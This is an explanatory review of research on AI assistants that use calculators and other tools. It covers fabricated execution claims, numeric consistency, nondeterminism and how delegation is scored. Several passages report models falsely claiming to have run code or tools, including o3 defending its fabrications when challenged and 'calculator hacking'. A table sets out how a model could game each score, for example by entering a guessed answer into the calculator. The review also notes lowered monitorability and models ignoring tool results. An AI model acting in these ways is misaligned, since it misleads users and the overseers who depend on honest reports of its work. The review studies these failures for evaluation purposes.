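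The changed arguments can't explain the fabrications, since a run with no tool call had no argument to change. Gemini-2.0-Flash behaved the same way on ordinary tasks. It made no call in 94% of them, and a separate check of the logs classed 51% as fabricated.

#### How the harness produced the fabrications

The model was supposed to write a line beginning with "Action:", wait for the result, and eventually write a line beginning with "Final Answer:". But the harness didn't stop the model after the action. If the model added a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted that answer and ended the run without carrying out the action.

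The nine commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action (a tool request) and a final answer together, filling in the result it predicted. The judge counted 272 of the 469 answers as fabrications. The rules for both estimates excluded replies such as refusals, statements of intention and answers containing only a placeholder. Gurram had no step-by-step logs for the four open models, including Hermes, so he couldn't confirm the same cause there.

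Native function calling, where the model writes calls in the format its developers trained it on, raised Qwen2.5-14B's tool use from 61% of runs with this harness to 93.5%. The model could therefore have fabricated a result without making any call in at most 6.5% of runs, compared with the 17% or 26% in the table. Gurram also suggests making the model stop after each action, or rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run.

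The harness is only partly responsible, however. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano used the same harness and almost always stopped after writing the action to wait for the tool, so the other models could have done so too. The rates are best read as describing a model and a harness together. They are weak evidence of how often the same model would invent a result in a well-built application, and the models are also old.

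Gurram repeated the comparison on a different set of tasks with real tools, including a calculator and a Python interpreter. Four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, so simulating the tools doesn't seem to be what caused the fabrication. But this test counted any confident answer without a successful tool call as a fabrication, including when a model worked out a sum without a tool. Neither figure therefore measures how often the models falsely claimed to have used one.

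#### What the fabrications did to other measurements

On 306 ordinary tasks, a simple text-matching score marked 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers as correct. A stricter check, which compared the log and the answer with the correct tool output, accepted 5.6%. The text-matching score was based mostly on whether the answer contained words from a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which an invented forecast for Mumbai also contains.

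Three human annotators had the same difficulty when they judged 100 replies using only these descriptions. They disagreed with the stricter check on 18 of the 85 replies it could score. In eight of those 18, the model had run no tool but described a plausible result.

Fabrication can make a model look robust. Across seven models, the changed argument raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, the share barely changed, from 94.9% to 95.4%. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gurram credited this model with rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments, but it was making almost no calls that could go wrong.

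Gurram also tested a monitor that withholds an answer if it contains a number missing from the tool outputs. The monitor can't catch a fabrication in a run without a tool call, because there is no output to compare the answer with. For tasks that always require a tool, simply checking whether the log contains a completed call would work.

### From o3 to newer models

The best-known investigation of fabricated execution is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which the AI research organisation Transluce published in April 2025. It is based on more than 1,000 test conversations with a version of OpenAI's o3 that couldn't run code and is no longer in use. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT. According to a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, it also "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user".

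The rate of 71 in 1,000 comes from tests rather than a sample of everyday use, so it isn't the rate that ordinary users would have encountered. The version that OpenAI released could run Python, which removes one obvious occasion for the false claim. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production.

Newer models still make such claims. *Claude Mythos Preview*'s system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of that 2026 model, contains one of the few published rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, describes a test with prompts that require a capability the model lacks. Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if from a command line or database, while Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an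 alternative.

Opus 4.6 therefore hallucinated on 74% of these prompts, although that figure covers all hallucinations, not just false claims about tools. The environmental-science audit found no fabricated runs in frontier models, but it searched only for certain wording, and its main mode gave the models a legitimate way to have code run. With Anthropic's prompts, the model could only decline the request or fake the result. A model may often fabricate runs when it has no way to have code run, even if it rarely does so otherwise.

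An assistant can also falsely claim to have used a tool other than a calculator. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "calculator hacking".

### Whether to call it deception

A model that falsely claims to have run a calculation isn't necessarily lying. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe lying as generating statements that the model believes to be false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise separates honesty from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. On either view, showing that a model lied requires evidence that no program ran and that the model in some sense had this information and stated the opposite.

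It is easier to argue that a model "knew" its statement was false when it claimed to have run a calculation than in most other cases. A model can be wrong about the Earth's temperature because it never learned the right value, but the conversation it is continuing shows whether a tool has returned a result. Claude Opus 4.5 could evidently use this information, since in AgentAM's tests it usually admitted that its tools were missing when the prompt told it to say so. But the instruction suggested that answer, so the result doesn't show what the model would have "known" without it.

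A model may also claim a calculation it never ran without aiming to mislead. Programming tutorials usually print the output below the code, and people who answer questions online often write that they ran something and got a certain result. A model trained on such text may continue the pattern, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition with the method taught in school. AgentAM's invented calls without a result support this explanation, since they would be a poor way to deceive anyone.

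To establish intent, researchers would need to test whether a model claims to have run a calculation more often when the claim would satisfy the user. They could ask it neutrally whether it has run anything, then ask again after the user has insisted on tested results. If it answered correctly in the neutral case and falsely claimed a run only under pressure, imitation would be a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one, because a demand for tested results also makes "I tested it" a more natural continuation.

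Reasoning in which a model states that it has no interpreter and then plans to claim otherwise would be much stronger evidence. Its absence proves little and may become less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it is harder to detect what the model is doing, for instance from its written reasoning.

A model's reaction to a user's challenge is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that is only continuing a story would also defend it, so the o3 model's elaborate justifications may not be a cover-up, even though they look like one. Similarly, the assistant that admitted its rook moves were hypothetical may just have been agreeing with an insistent user.

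None of the studies of false execution claims described here includes a test that would settle whether the model knows it skipped the calculation, so "fabricated execution" is a safer term than "deception". The answer would matter to developers. Making the model stop after each action should fix the problem if the model writes results before its harness has run the tool, but it would do little if the model knowingly conceals a skipped calculation.

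## Numeric consistency: whether the stated number matches its source

Even when a log shows that the calculator ran, the number the model then writes in its answer can differ from the calculator's output. Numeric consistency means that a stated number matches the tool's output, the rest of the answer or conversation, or the answers from repeated runs.

| The number should agree with | Consistent | Inconsistent |
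| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's output | The calculator returns 18,335.71 and the answer gives 18,335.71 | The calculator returns 18,335.71 and the answer gives 18,353.71 |
| The rest of the answer or conversation | "18,335.71, of which 5,585.71 is interest" | "18,335.71, of which 5,558.71 is interest" |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs all give 18,335.71 | Nine runs give 18,335.71 and one gives 18,412.36 |

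A consistent number can still be wrong. If the model enters 0.37 instead of 0.037, the calculator returns about 297,000, and the model can report that figure to the cent. If it uses simple interest instead of compound, it can add 471.75 every year until it reaches 17,467.50, and every line of its working will agree with the others. It can also make the same mistake in all ten runs.

Inconsistency is more informative, because two different values for the same quantity can't both be right. A user who subtracts 12,750 from 18,335.71 and doesn't get the stated interest has found an error without knowing the right answer. A mismatch with the tool's output usually means the model miscopied the result. Occasionally it could mean the model replaced an absurd result of 297,000 with a better figure, so researchers should record agreement with the tool and correctness separately.

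### When two numbers count as equal

Let t be the tool's output and s the stated number. There are four common rules for deciding whether they match:

- Exact match: s = t.
- Correct rounding: |s − t| ≤ u/2, where u is the unit of the last digit stated (1 for 18,336 and 0.01 for 18,335.71).
- Absolute tolerance: |s − t| ≤ a, where a is a fixed amount.
- Relative tolerance: |s − t| ≤ r|t|, where r is a fixed percentage.

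The table applies them to a tool output of 18,335.71, with an absolute tolerance of 1 and a relative tolerance of 0.1% (about 18.34).

| Stated number | Exact | Correctly rounded | Within 1 | Within 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18,335.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "about 18,336" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 18,335 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 18,353.71 | no | no | no | yes |
| 18,412.36 | no | no | no | no |

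The model wrote 18,353.71 instead of 18,335.71, swapping a 3 and a 5. The number is 18 too high, an error of only 0.098%, so it counts as correct under the 0.1% tolerance. "About 18,336" is correctly rounded but fails the exact match.

Some benchmarks allow much larger errors. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) lists SEC-QA, a set of questions about company filings, which accepts any value within 1% of the right answer. Under that rule, even 18,412.36 would pass, the figure the assistant gave at the start without calling the calculator.

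A tolerance makes sense when the reference answer is approximate. A model that only has to copy a number has no reason to be off by more than rounding, so the rounding rule is the better test of agreement with a tool. But the digits alone don't show whether "18,000" was correctly rounded to the nearest thousand or wrongly given as the exact amount. The rule also fails a model that truncates instead of rounding, as Gemini did in the ORCA benchmark when it turned a body mass index of 31.874 into 31.8. Zhu and colleagues use the rounding rule but double the allowance after a word like "about", so "about 18,335" would pass where "18,335" would not.

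The other rules also have problems. Exact match depends on how many digits the tool prints. In the first example, the calculator returned 18335.7107, so exact match would reject the correctly rounded answer 18,335.71. An absolute tolerance of 1 is strict for a bank balance but too loose to catch errors in an interest rate of 0.037. With a relative tolerance, the allowed error shrinks to zero as the true value approaches zero.

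### The right number with the wrong label

A number can match the tool's output exactly and still be the wrong one. Suppose a user wants to compare an investment's value after 5 years and after 10. The calculator returns 15,289.88 for 5 years and 18,335.71 for 10, but the assistant answers that the investment will be worth 15,289.88 after 10 years. This answer would pass any of the four rules because the number appears in the log. The monitor that Gurram tested would also miss the error, because it only flags numbers that are missing from the tool outputs.

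To catch this error, a provenance record has to include what the number measures as well as which tool call it came from.

The NumTrace benchmark checks such records for financial reports. It has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, mostly filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model writes search queries, quotes the lines it needs, writes a formula for each requested value, and then writes a short report with a citation after every number. The harness runs the searches and evaluates the formulas, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

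A program then uses text patterns to extract every numerical claim from the report. It matches each claim to one of the requested values, first by its citation and then by the quantity and period it describes. It records five fields for each claim, and the last column of the table shows what they would contain for the mix-up between 5 and 10 years.

| Field | Content | In the mix-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
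| Source | The exact place the number came from | The output of the 5-year calculation |
| Stated binding | What the answer says the number is: whose, which quantity, for what period, in what unit and with what scope | The balance after 10 years |
| Reference binding | What the number at that place really is | The balance after 5 years |
| Derivation | Copied from the source, or computed from logged inputs with a formula | Copied |
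| First visible stage | The first step whose logged output disagrees with the reference answer | The written answer |

The program judges each claim separately on value, binding and support. *Value* is whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. *Binding* is whether the number is attached to the right thing in the answer. *Support* is whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. In the mix-up, value passes but binding and support fail.

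Zhu and colleagues call a claim with a correct value and a wrong binding "right number, wrong account". For example, they asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares the Point72 group of investment managers held in the games company Take-Two Interactive at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which it had copied correctly from one member firm's filing, but the whole group held 2,854,645.

The value verdict alone is weaker than it sounds because it ignores factors of a thousand. Claude Opus 5.5 read a column printed in dollars as if it were in thousands of dollars and turned \$542 into "\$0.54 million". This figure passes on value but fails on binding because the unit is wrong.

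#### What the audit found

Zhu and colleagues tested three models. The percentages are shares of the claims that the program could score.

| Model | Claims scored | Value correct | Binding correct | Support correct | Right number, wrong account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

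The models rarely miscopied numbers, and probably did so even less often than the table suggests. A financial analyst checked 360 of the claims against the filings. The program had marked 31 of them as having the wrong value, but the analyst judged 26 of those 31 to be correct. A slip like 18,353.71 therefore seems uncommon in recent models, at least when the model has quoted the source line just before writing its report. But in Guo and colleagues' puzzles, copying errors were one reason older models sometimes failed even with a solver.

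Questions about the combined holdings of a group make up 11% of the benchmark but produced 44% of the right numbers with the wrong account. All three models got the binding right for fewer than half of these claims, and half of the errors gave one firm's own position as the group's total. The search step is partly responsible, because a model can't add up holdings that the search doesn't return. When Zhu and colleagues ran standard queries through it, it returned all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions they could check. Even when passages are missing, the model could still say which firm its figure covers. The benchmark has only nine usable groups, so the rates for these questions are uncertain.

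Comparing the numbers with the reference answers would have exposed most, but not all, of these errors. In 37 cases, the number matched the reference answer even though the binding was wrong. One question concerned the share of salary that Apple's executives could defer in fiscal 2022. The model correctly answered 50% but cited the document for 2024, which happens to give the same limit. This counts as an error, even though the user gets the right number, because the same method would have produced a wrong one if Apple had changed the limit in between.

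The exact rates depend heavily on the scoring program. It passed 70.8% of Claude's claims on binding before Zhu and colleagues corrected faults in it and 93.8% afterwards, although Claude's answers were the same. The program also left 37% of Claude's claims unscored, compared with 4% of GPT-6 Astra's, so the table is not a fair ranking. Part of the gap between value and binding also comes from the definitions. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs counts as a binding error, as does an answer off by a factor of a thousand, but many people would call both wrong answers.

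### Ten runs of the same task

NumTrace ran each question once per model, so it can't show whether a model would give the same number again. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* had six models attempt each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which produced 1,140 logs.

The study compares every pair of runs in two ways. For tool choice, it counts the tool names that would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn one run's sequence into the other's, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches the product list once and then calculates once, and another searches once and then calculates twice, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For arguments, it divides the number of inputs the two runs share at each step by the number of distinct inputs across both.

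| Tasks | Tool choice | Arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| The 3 computation tasks | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The choice of tool varied less than the arguments passed to it, and this difference was smaller for computation tasks. But this is weak evidence that calculation differs from other work, because there are only three computation tasks, all about a shop's inventory (one is to find the total value of its electronics).

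The argument score is also hard to interpret for a calculator, which takes a single expression. `12750 * (1 + 0.037) ** 10` and `12750 * 1.037 ** 10` give the same balance, but that step scores 0 because the text differs. It would also score 0 if one run had used 0.37 instead of 0.037, which makes the answer 16 times too large, so the score can't be used to tell a harmless rewrite from a serious mistake.

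The study found no significant relationship between variation in arguments and correctness (a correlation of 0.12), and concludes that the variation is benign. That may be true of differently worded emails, but the study can't establish it for calculations. Its published check for the electronics task requires only a product search in the right category, a calculator call and an answer that contains a number, so a run with the wrong total could count as correct. The study also found that steadier tool choice goes with more correct runs (90.2%, against 61.2% for less steady tool choice), but this is partly a result of the scoring, which counts a run as incorrect if it leaves out a required tool.

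The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. This is weak evidence about whether the numbers matched, since two replies can both give 18,335.71 in different sentences. A better test would extract the final number from each reply and compare the numbers under the rounding rule.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Even at a temperature of 0, hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because a server's rounding changes slightly with the number of requests it processes together. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his place of birth as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company made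 the calculations independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were the same.

These changes happen only where two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small model on the same texts individually and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 choices of the next token, 62 changed, and all 62 were among the 4.3% in which the scores of the two leading tokens were closest. When they ran the texts individually a second time, nothing changed. In another test, more precise number formats reduced the changes from 320 with a coarse 16-bit format to 45 with a finer 16-bit format and none with 32-bit numbers, which take about twice the memory and computing time.

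A change in 0.2% of tokens can affect many written solutions, because each solution has many tokens and everything after a change builds on it. On the GSM8K maths problems, 53.8% of the solutions differed in at least one token depending on whether the model ran on one problem or on a batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty then trained the model to separate its two leading tokens more clearly, which reduced the figure to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points. Many of the solutions that differed may do so only in wording and reach the same result.

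This suggests that delegating the calculation to a tool should make the final number more repeatable. A model copying 18,335.71 from a tool result presumably assigns each digit a high probability, so tiny rounding differences won't change them. When it works out 1.037^10 by itself, two digits could easily have nearly equal probabilities, and then rounding differences on a busy server could change the answer. Neither study tested this directly.

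Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, come closer to measuring whether answers stay the same. They ran five models ten times each on multiple-choice tests with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, the number that makes a random generator repeat its draws. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 50% of 100 college mathematics questions and 66.7% of professional accounting questions. On the mathematics questions, it never wrote the same text in all ten runs. The models are old, but the cause of the variation isn't specific to them. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding up models, its results were the same every time.

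A developer can easily miss the problem in testing. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, the model behaved identically at every batch size with 512-token inputs, but with 256-token inputs, the gap between the two leading tokens changed in about 54% of the steps. Someone who tested only the longer inputs would have concluded that the model was deterministic.

Providers can avoid the variation without slowing down every request. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in a fixed order and rolls back the output wherever the two disagree. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need this treatment.

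Some variation between runs comes from changes in outside data rather than from the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a database row or a web page from changing. If the user wants the final balance converted into euros, a tool that looks up the current exchange rate will return a different value tomorrow, and the assistant's answer should change with it. A fair comparison of repeated runs therefore has to replay the same tool outputs.

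### Consistently wrong

Banks and other financial firms may have to reproduce a decision for a regulator, so it is tempting for them to choose the most repeatable model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, built a test system for this purpose, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness. Models with tools had to decide what to do about suspicious transactions, proposed trades and errors in financial data, with 50 cases for each task. The experiment comprised 4,705 runs at temperature 0. A case counts as deterministic only if every run ends in the same decision, and the accuracy is that of the majority decision. These are some of the results:

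| Model and task | Same decision in every run | Same tool calls in every run | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trades | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, transactions | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trades | 86% | 58% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, transactions | 72% | 44% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% | 26% | 14.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B was perfectly repeatable on the trades largely because it chose "modify" for 82% of them, when that was the right decision for only 7 of the 50. Claude Sonnet 4 did much the same with the data errors, choosing to quarantine the data in 94% of cases when that was right in 5 of the 50.

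Across 21 combinations of model and task, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31). Khatchadourian reasonably concludes that neither can substitute for the other, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate relationship in either direction, and two of the combinations have only two cases each. An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and faithfulness to the evidence. Khatchadourian withdrew that result because it came from reconstructed rather than measured data. The new runs don't measure faithfulness, despite the harness's name.

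Atil and colleagues, by contrast, found that models which gave the same answer more often also tended to be more accurate, at least when the prompt included worked examples. But their mathematics results show that a firm could not rely much on this pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer in all ten runs on 89% of the questions and had a median accuracy of 38%. GPT-4o did so on 50% of the questions and had a median accuracy of 69%.

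Agreement between runs probably means more for calculated amounts than for these decisions. Runs that choose among only three or four options will often agree by chance, but two random slips are very unlikely to produce the same wrong balance to the cent. Ten matching balances are therefore good evidence against random slips, but not against a mistake in the method. If the model wrongly uses simple interest each time, all ten runs will give 17,467.50.

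## Turning the measures into a score

An assistant can answer correctly without using its calculator, or use the calculator and still answer incorrectly. Anyone who combines these results into a single score has to decide how much each one counts, and that decision can change which assistant scores highest.

The table applies four measures to six invented answers to the investment question, whose correct answer is 18,335.71. An answer is truthful about its method if it makes no false claim about that method, so an answer that doesn't mention its method passes. Agreement with the tool's output is undefined if the model didn't call the tool.

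| What the assistant does | Correct answer | Delegated | Agrees with tool output | Truthful about method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the calculator and reports 18,335.71 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Makes no call and answers 18,335.71 | yes | no | undefined | yes |
| Makes no call and answers 18,412.36 | no | no | undefined | yes |
| Calls the calculator, gets 18,335.71 and writes 18,353.71 | no | yes | no | yes |
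| Makes no call, answers 18,335.71 and claims to have run it in Python | yes | no | undefined | no |
| Enters 37% instead of 3.7%, gets about 297,000 and reports it | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |

The simplest score for an answer is the share of defined columns it passes. The balance of 297,000, which is 16 times too large, gets 75% because the model called the calculator, copied the result faithfully and made no false claim. The correct answer without a call scores lower, at 67%.

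Requiring a pass in every column doesn't help much. Only the first answer would pass, and a correct answer given without a tool call would score the same as an answer of 297,000.

No set of weights suits everyone. Someone who only wants to know the balance cares mainly about whether it is correct, while a bank's auditor also needs a log that shows where it came from. It is therefore better to publish the four rates separately.

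### Benchmarks that come close

The field has no agreed composite score for these measures, and "deterministic delegation" isn't an established name for one. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses "delegation" in a different sense, testing whether an assistant asks for permission before it acts. Its advice to report separate quantities instead of a single score also applies here.

The closest match is a study by Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, who train small models to solve maths problems with a calculator. On GSM8K, they report tool recall, which covers whether the model makes the calls it should, and observation consistency, which covers whether the results in the log match the calculator's. They also report a composite Tool Score. These are the results for Falcon-H1R-7B:

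| Stage | Correct answers | Tool recall | Observation consistency | Tool Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 77.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on solutions with calculator calls | 79.1% | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| After further training with rewards | 86.0% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Neither measure quite suits the six answers. A call counts as required if the reference solution contains a calculation, even if the model doesn't need help with it. Before training, the model got 77.4% of the problems right with a tool recall of 0, so it didn't need most of the "required" calls. Observation consistency also ignores the final answer, so a model that received 18,335.71 and wrote 18,353.71 in its answer would get the same score as one that copied the number correctly. Since the calculator supplies the results in the log, scores below 1 presumably come mostly from calls that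 couldn't run.

The Tool Score is also a poor guide to accuracy. When Dixit and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, it got 82.4% right with a Tool Score of 0.55. When they used all their rewards except the one for orderly working, it got 82.2% right with a Tool Score of 0.71. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests assistants on data about the Earth's systems, reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.36 between four measures of tool use and the score for numerical answers, so even the strongest correlation accounts for only 13% of the variation in that score.

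Other benchmarks leave out some of these measures or combine them into one label. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) compares the tools a model called with a reference list and doesn't score the final answer. The answers 18,353.71 and 297,000 would both get full marks because the model called the right tool. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), the label "incorrect" covers wrong, fabricated and untraceable numbers, so readers can't tell from the results how common each is.

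*TRACER* (2026) reports accuracy, traceability and the number of tool calls separately for questions about images. It also gives the model a finished log of tool calls and tests whether the model can answer correctly from it without further calls. A similar test for calculators would show how often a model misreports a result it already has.

### What each way of scoring misses

| Method | What it can miss |
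| --- | --- |
| Checking the log | Wrong inputs, unless the checker knows the right ones, and false claims in the answer's text |
| Searching the answer for words or numbers | Whether the model made a call, and claims in unexpected wording |
| Asking another model to judge | Whether the model made a call, if the judge doesn't see the log |
| Asking an expert | Plausible invented results, if the expert doesn't see the log |

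Gurram compared all four methods on the same runs. He measured agreement with the majority of his human annotators, who weren't necessarily experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. His text search scored −0.01, no better than chance. The model judges scored from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, and rewording the prompt could shift a single judge's score by 0.23 to 0.39.

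The three annotators, who saw only the task descriptions, agreed closely with one another (0.88 on a similar scale). On the 18 answers where they disagreed with the log check, Gurram compared both verdicts with the tools' correct output. The log check was right in 16 cases, and the other two were unclear. Gurram designed the log check himself, so an outside referee would have been more convincing. But the tools are simulations that return the same output every time, which leaves little room for bias.

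The study's main result, the effect of a changed argument on the share of wrong answers, also depended on the choice of method. On the same runs, the share rose by 22 percentage points according to the log check, rose by 2.5 points according to a panel of three model judges, and fell by 3.2 points according to the text search.

However, a log check can give wrong scores if its reference calls are wrong. In 360 of Gurram's 945 checkable tasks, the stored reference calls contradicted the question. He worked out the correct calls from the questions instead, which gave the models an average accuracy of 46.8%. Using the stored calls would have given 27.5%. A check can also miss correct actions if it is too literal. *DelegationBench* found that strict matching of tool arguments recognised fewer correct actions than human reviewers did. For a calculator, comparing the values of two expressions rather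 than their text avoids this problem.

Judges that score on a scale may be too lenient about small errors. In *FinTrace* (2026), a model judge gives four out of five to an answer with only minor numerical errors, so an answer of 18,353.71 might well get a four.

Experts can correct an automatic scorer, but usually only on a sample. A financial analyst checked claims for Zhu and colleagues and found that the program was wrong about roughly 20% of those it had failed for binding and 5% of those it had passed. The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the verdicts.

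The log is the best evidence of whether the model called the calculation tool and whether its answer matches the tool's result. False claims about how the model got its answer can be worded in many ways, so a model judge can look for them, and a person should check a sample of the judge's verdicts against the log.

### The accuracy cost of using a tool

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, found that three models did worse on GSM8K with a calculator than with written reasoning alone. To see where the losses came from, they changed one part of the setup at a time:

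| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-calling format, but no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure the "tool-use tax". For GPT-4.1-mini, they calculate that the format caused a loss of 4.0 percentage points and the procedure a loss of 37.9, while the calculator's results recovered 27.8, leaving a net loss of 14.1 points.

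The net loss is more convincing than the way they divide it. They measure the loss from the procedure with a calculator that returns nothing useful, so a model that relies on its output will fail even if it handles the procedure perfectly. This overstates the loss from the procedure. It also overstates the benefit of the working calculator, because part of that benefit is just the removal of failures that the useless calculator caused.

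They also present the loss as a problem of distracting text, because they had added irrelevant but plausible sentences to most of the questions. But the loss was larger on the original questions, where GPT-4.1-mini got 93.2% right by written reasoning and 75.4% with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points.

The models rarely needed the calculator. Written reasoning was enough for GPT-4.1-mini to solve 95% of the problems that it solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. The figures for the Qwen models were 90% and 94%. Grade-school problems rarely involve difficult arithmetic, so these results are weak evidence about long multiplications, where a calculator helps most models a great deal.

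The last row of the table shows that GPT-4.1-mini got 17.8% of the problems wrong even when the calculator supplied the final answer, so we can't assume that models use what a tool returns. Some of these failures may have been reasonable, since a model that enters one step of a problem and gets the answer to the whole problem has good reason to distrust the calculator.

Part of the loss can be avoided. The Qwen models often stopped after too few successful calls, so Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to detect when a model should continue. The program and a prompt to review each result together closed 76% of the gap for Qwen3-4B but only 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

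Newer models may not lose any accuracy when given tools. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from recent Japanese finance exams, tools raised every model's score, by up to 29.9 points. But those tools included web search as well as calculation, and *JFinBench* attributes the gains mainly to the missing knowledge the tools supplied, and partly to exact calculation on the computation questions.

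### Whether to require a call every time

A benchmark could require a call for every calculation or only for those the model would otherwise get wrong.

The argument for requiring every call is that calls can be audited. If the model enters 37% by mistake, anyone who reads the log can spot the error in seconds, whereas an answer without a call leaves no calculation to inspect. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, recommends reporting a number only if a trusted tool has computed it and it passes a check. In *CIFQA* (2026), a system for financial questions, programs separate from the language model do all the arithmetic.

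A fixed rule that requires a tool call for every calculation is also easier to test, because it needs only one log per task. A rule based on whether the model needs the tool also requires running each task without it, and repeating those runs for every new model.

However, requiring a tool call for every calculation does not guarantee a correct answer. *CIFQA* claims exact numerical correctness, but its language model still interprets the question and writes the final reply, so it could choose the wrong rate or miscopy the result. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in transcripts of cognitive tests and leaves all the scoring to fixed functions. Its models still sometimes fabricated evidence to justify wrong scores, so the developers added another model to check the others' work.

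One argument against requiring every call is that each call takes time and costs money. Sato argues for solving problems without tools when possible, because systems without tools are simpler and easier to maintain. He also points out that models can make mistakes in deciding whether to call a tool or in using its result. A fixed rule would remove only the mistakes in deciding, and the losses on GSM8K suggest that those in using the result can be large.

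The case for requiring a call is weak for 20 + 20 but stronger for bank balances, drug doses and grid limits, because someone may have to check those numbers later. A workable compromise would be to require a call above a fixed level of difficulty, such as for any calculation with a power or a three-digit factor. This rule wouldn't depend on the model, and it would cover both the investment question and the 127 × 82 that GPT-5.2 got wrong. The benchmark could still report the targeting gap for readers who care more about unnecessary calls.

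The rule should apply only if the model can choose whether to delegate a calculation. In a system like *CIFQA*, the software sends every calculation to a program, so a delegation rate of 100% describes the software and not the model's judgment.

### How each score can be gamed

A developer who trains a model to raise one of these scores may get a higher score without a more useful model.

| Score | How a model could raise it | What would expose this |
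| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | Look up the published answers | The log of its searches |
| Delegation rate | Make needless calls, such as `1 + 1` | The expressions in the log |
| Agreement with the tool's output | Guess the answer and enter it in the calculator | The expressions in the log |
| Truthfulness about method | Never mention the method | Asking how it got the number |
| Share of wrong answers | Refuse difficult questions | The share of questions it answers |

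A model could do well on several scores with one call that calculates nothing. If it guesses 18,412.36 and enters `18412.36` in the calculator, the calculator returns the same number. The call counts as delegation, the model's answer matches the tool's output, and a statement that it used a calculator would be true.

Models sometimes look up published answers, but this was rare in the only audit that gives a figure. *JFinBench* had a language model read every attempt made with tools, and it found that 8 of 11,556 had used answer material. These attempts scored zero.

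Ignored outputs are more common. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) used a language model to check more than 32,000 maths solutions for conflicts between the solving model's reasoning and the tool's result. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the solving model followed its own reasoning. A delegation rate would count all of these as successes, so it should be reported with a measure of agreement.

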